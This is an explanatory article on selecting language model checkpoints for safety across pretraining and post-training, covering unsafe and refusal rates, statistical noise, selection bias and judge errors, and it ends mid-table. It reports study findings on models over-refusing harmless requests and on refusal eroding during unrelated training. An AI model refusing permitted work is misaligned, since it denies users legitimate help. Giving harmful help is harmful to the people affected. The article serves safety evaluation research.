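# Choosing among language model checkpoints for safety before and after post-training

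## What is chosen, and what a safety ranking is

Training a large language model produces many versions of it. The training software saves the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, at regular intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Developers also repeat and vary training runs, so a project can end with hundreds of candidates. They release one checkpoint or an average of several, and choosing which ones to use is called checkpoint selection.

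When a developer chooses a checkpoint matters if they want the safest model, because a model behaves very differently before and after safety training. The checkpoint with the best safety score before that training may not still have it afterward. No published study seems to have ranked many pretraining checkpoints for safety, given each the same safety training and reported how much of the ranking survived. The evidence comes from experiments that each cover part of this.

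### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" weighted towards maths, code and instructions, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that include long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and rarely refuses requests. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared released OLMo checkpoints from successive stages and found that the base model rarely refused, while all the later checkpoints refused nearly every test prompt.

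Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests, and can be part of SFT if developers include harmful requests and suitable refusals in the data. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) did this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, a controlled experiment on small models that used 100,000 instruction examples, including refusals.

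Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method in open models, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference. Some labels are wrong, which can affect both training and the choice of model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, for instance when a program confirms that the final number is correct.

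A training stage can change a model's safety even when safety isn't its aim. Lu and colleagues used RL to train models to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. In one version of their model, refusal of harmful requests fell by 16.9 percentage points during this training. They call such a loss refusal erosion and define it as the refusal rate after SFT minus the rate after the later stage.

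### Where the candidates come from

The simplest way to get candidate checkpoints is to save one training run at different steps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrained a small OLMo 2 model and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in midtraining and SFT, every 500 in DPO and every 200 in RL. Checkpoints from the same run can differ substantially. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models that handle Arabic. One of them, ALLaM, refused 39.9% of harmless prompts at checkpoint 50 and 19.5% at checkpoint 200, while its refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed above 92%.

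A developer can also rerun the same recipe with another random seed, which changes chance elements of training such as the order of the data. Zbib and colleagues ran each of their selected recipes with three seeds. Refusal of harmful prompts varied little, with standard deviations between 0.41 and 1.10 points, but one model, Fanar, was still above a 90% threshold in two runs and below it in the third.

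The candidates can also come from different training recipes. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for the SFT stage of their 32-billion-parameter model. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes varying the data mixture and training procedure of a model for text and images. Lu and colleagues built six versions of a base model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining.

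Candidate checkpoints from one model family can differ greatly in safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve released OLMo 3 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, compared with 3.0% for the checkpoint after SFT for ordinary chat and 55.7% for one that had gone straight from pretraining into general RL.

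### Scoring a single checkpoint

Those percentages are unsafe rates. To get one, a developer sends the model *n* harmful requests, collects *K* answers to each, and has a judge, usually another language model, mark every answer. Let *h* be 1 if an answer gives substantive help with the harmful request and 0 if it does not. Then

U = (1 / nK) × (sum of *h* over all answers).

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) defines attack success rate as the share of harmful prompts that lead to unsafe compliance. This rate depends on the prompts, judge and settings as much as on the model.

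A safety ranking also depends on how missing answers are counted. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that Latif and colleagues audited, produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the requests in one benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting each missing answer as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7% with no change in the model, even though a model that reaches its length limit while reasoning hasn't refused the request.

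The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. It is easy to measure. Lu and colleagues searched the first 300 characters of each answer for ten stock phrases such as "I cannot", and a trained classifier agreed with the result on 97–99% of answers. But subtracting the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% doesn't give the unsafe rate, because an answer can fail to refuse without giving harmful help. In a human audit by Zbib and colleagues, 44 answers to harmful prompts contained no effective refusal: 25 gave harmful help, 9 mixed refusal with leaked content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user somewhere safe. So two checkpoints with equal refusal rates can differ in how much harm they help with.

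This matters most for base models, which often fail to give a usable answer. On XSTest, a short English test, Neuwinger and colleagues recorded an unsafe rate of 0.0% for the Llama 3.1 base model, but fewer than half of its replies were fit to score. On a multilingual test, the same model had an attack success rate of 19.8%. Anyone who ranks base checkpoints for safety has to check first how many of the replies were usable.

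Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines, and the other two numbers are misleading without it. A model that refuses every request has an unsafe rate of 0% and a refusal rate of 100%, so it ranks first on either measure. Such a model is easy to make. When Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned five models on refusals alone, three were declining more than 80% of harmless prompts by training step 10, and the other two were by step 30.

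Milder cases occur among released models. Neuwinger and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B gave no unsafe answers to 200 harmful English prompts, while Gemma-4-31B-IT gave unsafe answers to 6.5% of them. On harmless prompts across 60 languages, GPT-OSS-20B declined 31.8% and Gemma declined 3.2%. This gap in refusals may be somewhat inflated, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Which model should rank higher depends on what it will be used for.

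Zbib and colleagues deal with this by setting a floor. They require candidates to refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts and, among those that pass, choose the one that refuses the fewest harmless prompts. They call the 90% figure illustrative, but some such rule is hard to avoid because many pairs of candidates have no natural order. Their Qwen 7B model refused 92.4% of harmful and 18.6% of harmless prompts after SFT, against 89.5% and 13.7% after DPO. The SFT version does better on harmful prompts and worse on harmless ones, and it ranks first only because the DPO version misses the floor. A safety ranking is therefore an order of candidates on a particular measure, which must be stated with the ranking.

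### A new order and a new winner

Suppose a developer ranks some checkpoints, puts all of them through refusal training, and ranks them again. The training can reorder the candidates because it changes every candidate's weights and may change some more than others. Selection leaves the weights unchanged and only determines which model the developer releases. Choosing on the later score therefore changes the released model only when the two rankings disagree about first place.

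The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of candidates. Count the pairs that stand in the same order in both rankings, subtract the pairs that stand in opposite order, and divide by the number of pairs:

τ = (same order − opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0 on average. In this simple version, a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator. Other versions correct for ties.

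Here are four invented checkpoints, with their unsafe rates in per cent before refusal training and three ways things might turn out afterwards:

| Checkpoint | Before | After: A and B swap | After: C and D swap | After: B, C and D reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 34 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| C | 41 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| D | 46 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Safest | A | B | A | A |
| Tau against "before" | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

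Four checkpoints make six pairs. If A and B swap places, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and the top checkpoint changes from A to B. If C and D swap instead, tau is also 0.67, but A stays on top. If B, C and D reverse their order behind A, three pairs keep their order and three reverse, so tau is zero, but choosing A early would still have been right.

With more candidates, Kendall's tau can be more misleading about whether the top choice changes. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs. Swapping the top two changes the winner but leaves tau at 43/45, or 0.96. Reversing the nine below the top one lowers tau to −0.6 but leaves the winner unchanged. An early choice can therefore fail despite a high tau or hold despite a low one.

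Tau also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between candidates. For someone who has to release a model, a more useful figure is often the final unsafe rate of the candidate chosen early minus that of the best candidate available. When A and B swap, this difference is 6 − 4, or two percentage points. Whether it matters depends on how the model will be used and whether the test can detect a difference that small.

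Real numbers can come out oddly. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on their safety data and measured the success of multilingual attacks before and after. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Base model | Before | After safety SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-v1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Olmo-3 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Apertus | 12.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | 19.8 | 0.9 |

Of the ten pairs, four keep their order, five reverse and one ends in a tie, so tau is −0.1. The model with the lowest rate beforehand ranks fourth after training, but its final rate is only 0.6 points above the lowest (1.1 against 0.5). The example is at best suggestive evidence against choosing early, because the five models come mostly from different developers and are not checkpoints of one run. They also all lie within 1.6 points of each other after training, so sampling error could account for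 some of the new order.

Rankings can also change without any training. In the same study, attacks using the original English prompts succeeded 0.0% of the time against Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and 13.0% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. After translation into other languages, the same attacks succeeded 13.7% of the time against Olmo and 5.3% against Llama. A developer who tests in English before post-training and in many languages afterwards could therefore wrongly attribute a change in ranking to the training. A fair comparison uses the same test at both stages, so that only the stage differs.

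### Three points at which to choose

A developer can choose a single base checkpoint before post-training and take only that one through the later stages. This takes little extra compute, because the candidates already exist as by-products of pretraining. The risk is that the scores may not predict how the model behaves after post-training.

Choosing after a post-training stage means comparing models much closer to the one people will use, but each candidate has to go through the stage first. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, each of the four SFT runs took 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. That costs about $18,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. They then spent about 12 more hours on evaluation, merging and confirming the checkpoint. Developers also have to decide which stage to stop at. In the OLMo 3 chat models that Latif and colleagues tested,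 the last checkpoint was not the safest, as the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% at the end of RL.

The remaining option is to choose after averaging the weights of several checkpoints into one model. Unlike selection, averaging creates weights that no training run produced, so the new model needs its own safety test. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), for example, the developers first picked the single checkpoint they would have released, then tested various averages against it.

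In practice the points overlap. The LFM2 developers scored their candidate runs and averaged the best ones. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging checkpoints before post-training. Scores for individual checkpoints were noisy from one step to the next during the main part of pretraining, and the final base model that went on to alignment was a merge. Both decisions were based on capability scores. LFM2 used an internal suite of text-and-image tasks, and the Nemotron comparison of merged and single checkpoints used average accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

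## How well a safety test can tell checkpoints apart

A safety test uses a limited set of prompts, and another set would give a somewhat different unsafe rate. When checkpoints have similar rates, this chance variation can decide which one ranks first. A developer who sees the ranking change after refusal training therefore needs to know how much it would have changed by chance alone.

### The error in one unsafe rate

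Suppose a checkpoint's true unsafe rate is *p*, and a developer measures it with *n* randomly drawn requests and one answer to each. The measured rate will typically miss *p* by about one standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a true unsafe rate of 5% and 300 prompts, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/300) = 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points. About 95% of such tests give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or between 2.5% and 7.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

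The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. In many safety tests they aren't, because developers add paraphrases or translations of the same request. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from MGSM, a maths test that poses 250 questions in several languages, for a total of 2,500. The simple formula gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but treating each question and its translations as one group raised it to 1.62. Similarly, 300 harmful prompts in ten languages give a less precise estimate than 3,000 separate prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions. It cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

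The standard error formula also fails when a checkpoint gives no unsafe answers. If it gives none in 300, the estimated standard error is zero, yet a model with a true unsafe rate of 1% would get the same result about one time in twenty.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

If ten checkpoints have true unsafe rates that average 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each is tested on its own 300 prompts, the test adds an error of 1.26 points. This raises the standard deviation of the measured rates to √(1² + 1.26²) = 1.61 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations from the mean, so the checkpoint that looks safest will have a measured unsafe rate of about 2.5%, which is about 2.5 points below the average.

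Most of that lead is luck. True differences account for 1²/(1² + 1.26²), or 39%, of the variance in the scores, so the expected real lead is 39% of 2.5 points, or about 1.0 point, and the checkpoint's true unsafe rate is more like 4%. Statisticians call this selection bias. The checkpoint with the lowest of ten scores tends to be safer than average and also to have drawn prompts it happened to handle well, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next test or to users.

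Choosing a checkpoint by its test score still beats choosing at random by about a point. But the safest of the ten checkpoints is on average 1.5 points better than the mean, so the developer loses about half a point to noise in the test.

Noise in the test also changes how the checkpoints rank. If the developer repeated the test on new prompts, with no training in between, Kendall's tau between the two rankings would average only about 0.25. (For normally distributed scores, the expected tau is (2/π) arcsin *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores, here 0.39.) A tau of 0.25 between rankings before and after refusal training would therefore not be evidence that the training changed the ranking. A developer can measure how much noise alone changes the ranking by testing the same checkpoints twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*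 includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from one model, so any difference must be noise.

Better tests narrow the gap between a checkpoint's apparent lead and its real lead. The table continues the example, assuming that half of the error variance comes from differences in prompt difficulty that affect every checkpoint equally, and a quarter comes from randomness in the answers.

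| Test given to the ten checkpoints | Error that affects the order (points) | Seeming lead of the winner | Real lead | Tau between two such tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 separate prompts each | 1.26 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| The same 300 prompts for all | 0.89 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.38 |
| The same 300, five answers to each | 0.69 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.47 |
| The same 3,000, five answers to each | 0.22 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.81 |

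Shared prompts help because an unusually hard set raises every candidate's unsafe rate and mostly leaves the order alone. In Miller's formula, the standard error of the difference between checkpoints A and B is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B),

where *r* is now the correlation between their scores on the same prompts. With separate prompts *r* is zero, and the difference between two checkpoints near 5% has an error of 1.78 points. If *r* is 0.5, the error falls to 1.26 at no extra cost.

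Asking each question several times reduces prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging *K* answers per question divides the variance from prediction noise by *K*. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test if they answer separate questions, 8 points if they answer the same questions, and 2 to 4 points if their answers to the same questions are also averaged. All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, so the size of the gain on safety prompts is unknown.

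Repeating the same questions doesn't remove data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two deterministic models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Rerunning them gives the same scores every time, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their order. A plot of unsafe rates over successive checkpoints has the same weakness, and it can look smooth and convincing because every point uses the same prompts.

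Miller advises against removing prediction noise by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always take its most likely next token. In one of his examples, with true-or-false questions, this triples the variance that comes from the questions. A test at temperature zero also measures behaviour that users won't see if the released model runs at a higher temperature.

Even a good test leaves some bias in the winner's score. To get an unbiased score, the developer has to settle on a checkpoint and then test it on prompts that weren't used to choose it. In the original example, the winner would average about 4% on a second test of 300 prompts, with a standard error of 1.1 points.

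### What selection gained in real training runs

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much a developer gains by choosing among the checkpoints of an SFT run. They tested the checkpoints on mathematics and common-sense questions and didn't measure safety. They collected 75 completed runs on models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most runs had 10 or 11 saved checkpoints, and some had 31. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst.

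To see how much of this spread a developer could use, they took 60 maths runs, chose a checkpoint from each on validation questions, and scored the choice on separate test questions. One rule chose the checkpoint with the most correct validation answers. Another chose the lowest validation loss, which means the checkpoint that gives the reference answers the highest probability. The gains from choosing by correct answers, in percentage points of test accuracy, were:

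| Choosing by correct answers on about 310 validation questions, compared with | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| the same rule with 32 questions | +0.32 | +0.10 to +0.56 |
| choosing by validation loss | +0.71 | +0.25 to +1.22 |
| keeping the last checkpoint | +0.01 | −0.33 to +0.35 |

More validation data helped, and choosing checkpoints by the number of correct answers worked better than choosing them by validation loss. Neither result shows that selection was worth doing, because a developer could have just kept the last checkpoint. Counting correct answers looked good by comparison largely because the checkpoints chosen by validation loss were 0.70 points worse than the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues call the gain from counting correct answers over keeping the last checkpoint unresolved, and the interval allows for a gain or a loss of a third of a point. The average gain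 was positive in nine of the 19 combinations of model and training set-up and negative in ten.

They then fixed the analysis in advance and trained 12 new models on common-sense questions. Using 1,024 validation questions instead of 32 improved the checkpoint choices by 0.87 points. The gain over the last checkpoint was +0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.22, which again included zero.

Their data also show selection bias directly. They split each run's test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. It was 1.33 points better on the half used for choosing but 0.05 points better on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from reusing the same questions.

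Selection bias affects safety scores as much as maths scores, because it arises whenever someone picks the best of several noisy numbers. As in maths, a safety selection method should beat the last checkpoint, not just a weak rival method. The sizes of the gains in maths probably don't carry over to safety. Maths training pushes the model towards what Chang and colleagues measured, which makes the last checkpoint a strong default. Safety can get worse during training aimed at something else, as in the refusal erosion that Lu and colleagues found. Safety scores can also differ between checkpoints by much more than 3.5 points. ALLaM's over-refusal fell by 20 points between two checkpoints of one run, and a modest test can detect a gap of that size.

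### Randomness in the answers and in fine-tuning

Refusal decisions vary from one attempt to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of prompts. Some of this variation came from mixing temperatures. The five seeds disagreed on 13 to 24% of prompts at a temperature of 1.0, and on 5 to 12% at zero. The variation at zero comes partly from the judge and probably also from rounding differences in the graphics processors.

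Those percentages are less of a problem for a ranking than they sound, because a prompt that flips towards refusal in one run can offset another that flips towards compliance. The standard error formula for one answer per prompt also already includes this noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label across all 20 answers on 92.5% of prompts. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

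That advice suits someone deciding whether a model refuses a particular prompt. For an unsafe rate, averaging the answers is better than taking the majority label, because a majority vote records a prompt as safe even if the model helps two times in ten, and a user who wants the harmful answer can ask again. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one full compliance, and for half of them the expected number of attempts needed to get one was two or fewer. Two checkpoints with the same average unsafe rate can therefore differ in how often they refuse all five times when a user repeats a prompt five times, and a developer who cares about persistent users should rank checkpoints by how often they do so.

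The seed used in fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets with no safety examples. They trained each combination with five seeds, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and tested each checkpoint on the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes gave harmful help on 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. The standard error near those rates is about 2 points, and five scores that differed only by that error would usually span less than 5 points. The seed therefore probably made a real difference here, although this was the widest gap among many settings.

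Other results held across seeds. Both models became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning on either dataset. Llama's unsafe rate also rose on average at higher temperature, but this effect was smaller, and Fraser and colleagues note that someone who had trained only one model could have reached a different conclusion.

The treatment of seed variation depends on whether the developer is choosing among finished models or base checkpoints. A real difference between seeds among five finished models is a good reason to release the safest one. But when each base checkpoint has gone through refusal training only once, a lucky seed can make a poor checkpoint look good. The developer has to repeat the refusal training with several seeds per base checkpoint, because adding prompts to the test won't fix this. Differences between pretraining runs add further variation.

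### How a judge can change the order

So far the judge has been perfect. Suppose instead that it misses a share *m* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. A checkpoint with a true unsafe rate *u* then gets a measured rate of

u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f.

If the judge's miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f* are the same for every candidate, the measured rates are wrong but their order is right, as long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1. The order can change when the judge makes more mistakes on one candidate than on another. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as the style of the answers could raise a safety judge's miss rate by as much as 0.24 on the same dataset. For example, if checkpoint A is unsafe on 5% of prompts and B on 4%, and the judge misses 34% of A's harmful answers but only 10% of B's, with no false alarms, then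 A scores 3.3% and B scores 3.6%. A wrongly looks safer, and testing on more prompts would only make the developer more confident in that order.

A judge influenced by writing style is a particular risk when comparing rankings before and after post-training, because fine-tuning changes how a model writes. The judge may score an assistant's tidy answer differently from a base model's rambling one, even if both contain the same harmful help.

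Judges disagree in ways that depend on the model. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two common judges on about 5.3 million answers from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. The gap between the judges varied with the model and the attack, enough to change some rankings. *MUSE* (2026) reports a smaller test on 190 conversation turns, in which GPT-4o marked 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 marked 4.7%. The two agreed on 83.7% of the labels, but in all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o was the one that marked it. A harsher judge like this can reorder the candidates if the extra failures fall unevenly among them.

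Larsen's data make it possible to separate the judge from the scoring rule. Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their labels give these unsafe rates:

| Judge | Only full compliance counts as unsafe | Partial help counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.3% | 19.6% |

The scoring rule can also change how models rank. With Claude as the judge, Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of requests, the lowest share among Larsen's four models, so it ranks last if partial help counts as unsafe. But many of its other answers gave only partial help, and it fully complied with about 7% of requests. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B fully complied with 8.3% on average, so at least one of them ranks below Gemma if only full compliance counts.

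A judge can label the same answer differently on different runs. When a model repeated an answer word for word to the same prompt, Claude's labels differed for 3.6% of the pairs from Qwen 2.5 and 0.4% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Larsen ran Claude at its default temperature, which probably contributed. A developer can reduce this noise by running the judge at temperature zero.

Refusal detectors that search for stock phrases miss refusals in unfamiliar words and count them as successful attacks. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared judges across many models and found that a rule-based judge of this type consistently gave higher attack success rates than language model judges. If refusal training teaches one checkpoint to say "I cannot" and another to redirect the user politely, the detector will score the first as safer. Responses that correctly receive the same label can also differ greatly in toxicity.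 Fraser and colleagues give an example of two answers to a request for insults. Their judge marked both as fulfilling the request, but a tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 gave one 0.04 and the other 0.90.

Attacks make judging harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 samples with human-verified labels. On adversarial tests, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance and tended to overstate the attacks' success. This result concerns prompts designed to break a model, so it isn't a reason to dismiss judges on plain harmful requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that different judges' verdicts on individual answers were only moderately correlated, so it reported results under several judges.

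A developer can do the same, and can also have people label a random sample of each leading candidate's answers to estimate the judge's error rates on that candidate. If two reasonable judges disagree about first place, the developer should use the human labels to decide. Preference labels also contain errors, so agreement with them can't replace these checks.

### Using the training log instead

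Testing every checkpoint is expensive, so some methods try to avoid it. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) describes a way to rank checkpoints using only what an RL run has already recorded. For each training question, the log contains several answers, their rewards and the probabilities the model gave to their tokens. The method takes the questions from the last 100 training steps before a checkpoint and measures the model's uncertainty about each one as the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of its answers. It then scores the checkpoint by its average reward on the most uncertain few per cent of these questions. The idea is that nearly every checkpoint can answer the easy questions, so the hard ones tell them apart.

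Nguyen and colleagues tested this method on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They trained each model on three maths datasets with three seeds, and chose among ten checkpoints per run. Each dataset had 12 combinations of model and test, and the method found the best or joint-best checkpoint in 6, 9 and 5 of them. The usual approach, choosing by reward on a separate validation set, did worse, and on one dataset it never found the best or joint-best checkpoint.

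These results are weaker than they look. The researchers chose the percentage of questions to keep by checking accuracy on MATH-500, which was also one of their four tests. For their smallest model they kept 3%, which at their batch size leaves about 24 questions to score a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is also scored on different questions, so the comparison loses the benefit of shared prompts. On one small test, the method's average was 7.5% with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, compared with 6.7% for keeping the last checkpoint.

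A log of maths rewards contains no information about harmful requests, so a method that relies on it could pick the checkpoint whose refusals have eroded most. The method might work for safety if the RL stage included harmful prompts and rewarded suitable refusals, but Nguyen and colleagues tested it only on maths. Concentrating on uncertain cases does fit Larsen's finding that models' answers were least consistent on the prompts with more compliance. A developer with a limited budget could use the training log to narrow down the candidates, then run a proper safety test on those that remain.

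### How large a test has to be

Miller gives a formula for the number of shared prompts needed to detect a difference δ between two models:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ².

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the models' expected scores, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances from randomness in each model's answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per prompt. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table applies it to two checkpoints with unsafe rates near 5%, on the same assumptions as the earlier example:

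| True difference | Separate prompts for each, one answer | Shared prompts, one answer | Shared prompts, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 830 | 410 | 250 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | 930 | 560 |
| 1 point | 7,500 | 3,700 | 2,200 |

Sampling five answers per prompt requires fewer prompts but more computing. To detect a 2-point difference, a test needs 560 prompts with five answers each, or 2,800 answers per checkpoint, compared with 930 prompts with one answer each. Adding prompts is therefore better unless good new ones are hard to find.

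By this standard, many published tests are too small to separate good candidates. When unsafe rates are near 5%, a test with 440 shared prompts and one answer to each can reliably detect differences of about 3 points or more. Latif and colleagues found a gap of only 0.9 points between the OLMo 3 chat models after SFT and after RL, which is four answers on a 440-prompt test. Tests of base models need even more prompts. At an unsafe rate of 39%, such as the OLMo 3 base model's, the variance is five times as large as at 5%, so detecting the same difference takes about five times as many prompts.

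These numbers are for one planned comparison. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally safe, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about two pairs as different. So the developer should use one set of prompts to pick a candidate, then compare it with the checkpoint they would otherwise have released, usually the last one, on a second set. The second set should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change the decision. If that difference is 2 points, the set needs roughly 900 independent prompts with one answer each, or 600 with five answers each. If the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, the safety score shouldn't decide the release, and the developer can choose based on over-refusal, capability or cost.

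## Choosing a checkpoint before post-training

Choosing early saves compute, but it finds the safest model only if the safest base checkpoint is still the safest after post-training. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that allow a small check of this, although the paper is about making DPO less sensitive to faulty preference data.

### Four base models before and after training

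Liu and colleagues trained four base models with several methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answer pairs labelled for safety, and tested them on held-out prompts from the same set. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge called MD-Judge rated unsafe. Dr.DPO is a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Base model | Before | After SFT | After DPO | After Dr.DPO |
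|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2 | 70.6 | 20.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5 | 69.9 | 26.6 | 4.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 73.3 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 17.0 |
| Tau against "before" | – | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Points lost by choosing Qwen early | – | 1.9 | 9.3 | 0.0 |

Before training, Qwen leads by almost 35 points. After DPO, it is 9.3 points behind a Llama model less than half its size. The published percentages move in steps of about an eighth of a point, which implies roughly 800 test prompts. With that many prompts, the 9.3-point gap is about five standard errors, so noise in the test can't easily explain it. The paper reports only one figure for each model and method, so a second DPO run might still give a different result.

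The ranking after SFT is much less informative, because the four models' unsafe rates are within 2.6 points of each other and each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. It is clear, though, that SFT on this data more than doubled Qwen's unsafe rate and eliminated its lead.

A second judge, Nemotron Safety Guard, ranks the base models in the same order but ranks the SFT models very differently. In its ranking, Pythia goes from last place to first, with an unsafe rate of 26.3% against Qwen's 52.9%, and tau is −0.67. After DPO, the two judges again give the same order.

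These four are different models rather than checkpoints of one run, and four is a very small sample. Two unrelated rankings of four items will have a tau of 0.67 or higher one time in six. Neuwinger and colleagues put five base models through safety SFT and got a tau of −0.1. The tau values are therefore weak evidence of how well base scores predict final safety in general.

The bottom row of the table is more useful. DPO and Dr.DPO use the same base models and preference data, yet choosing Qwen early loses 9.3 points with one method and nothing with the other. Across the six preference methods in the paper, the loss ranges from zero to 9.5 points. A developer who chooses early is therefore also relying on a particular training method, and the choice can turn out to be wrong if the team changes the method later.

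### Equal after SFT, different after DPO

Qwen, Llama and Pythia models differ in size, data and much else. Lu and colleagues removed nearly all of those differences. The six versions, or branches, of their base model all started from one OLMo 2 checkpoint with a billion parameters, saved at about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each branch got its last 500 million tokens from a single source:

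- ordinary web text
- web text chosen by a different filter
- writing about norms and how AI models should behave
- safety text
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

The safety text wasn't a list of refusals. It contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

All six then went through the same SFT and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset that isn't aimed at safety. The researchers repeated both stages with three seeds. They measured refusal on three sets of harmful prompts, leaving out prompts that also appeared in the sources of the safety text. They also put the original checkpoint through SFT and DPO with no extra pretraining. The last column here is the second minus the third:

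| Last 500 million tokens | Refusal after SFT (%) | Lost during DPO (points) | Refusal after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pretraining | 87.6 | 37.8 | 49.8 |
| Web text | 89.5 | 32.2 | 57.3 |
| Safety text | 88.2 | 24.0 | 64.2 |

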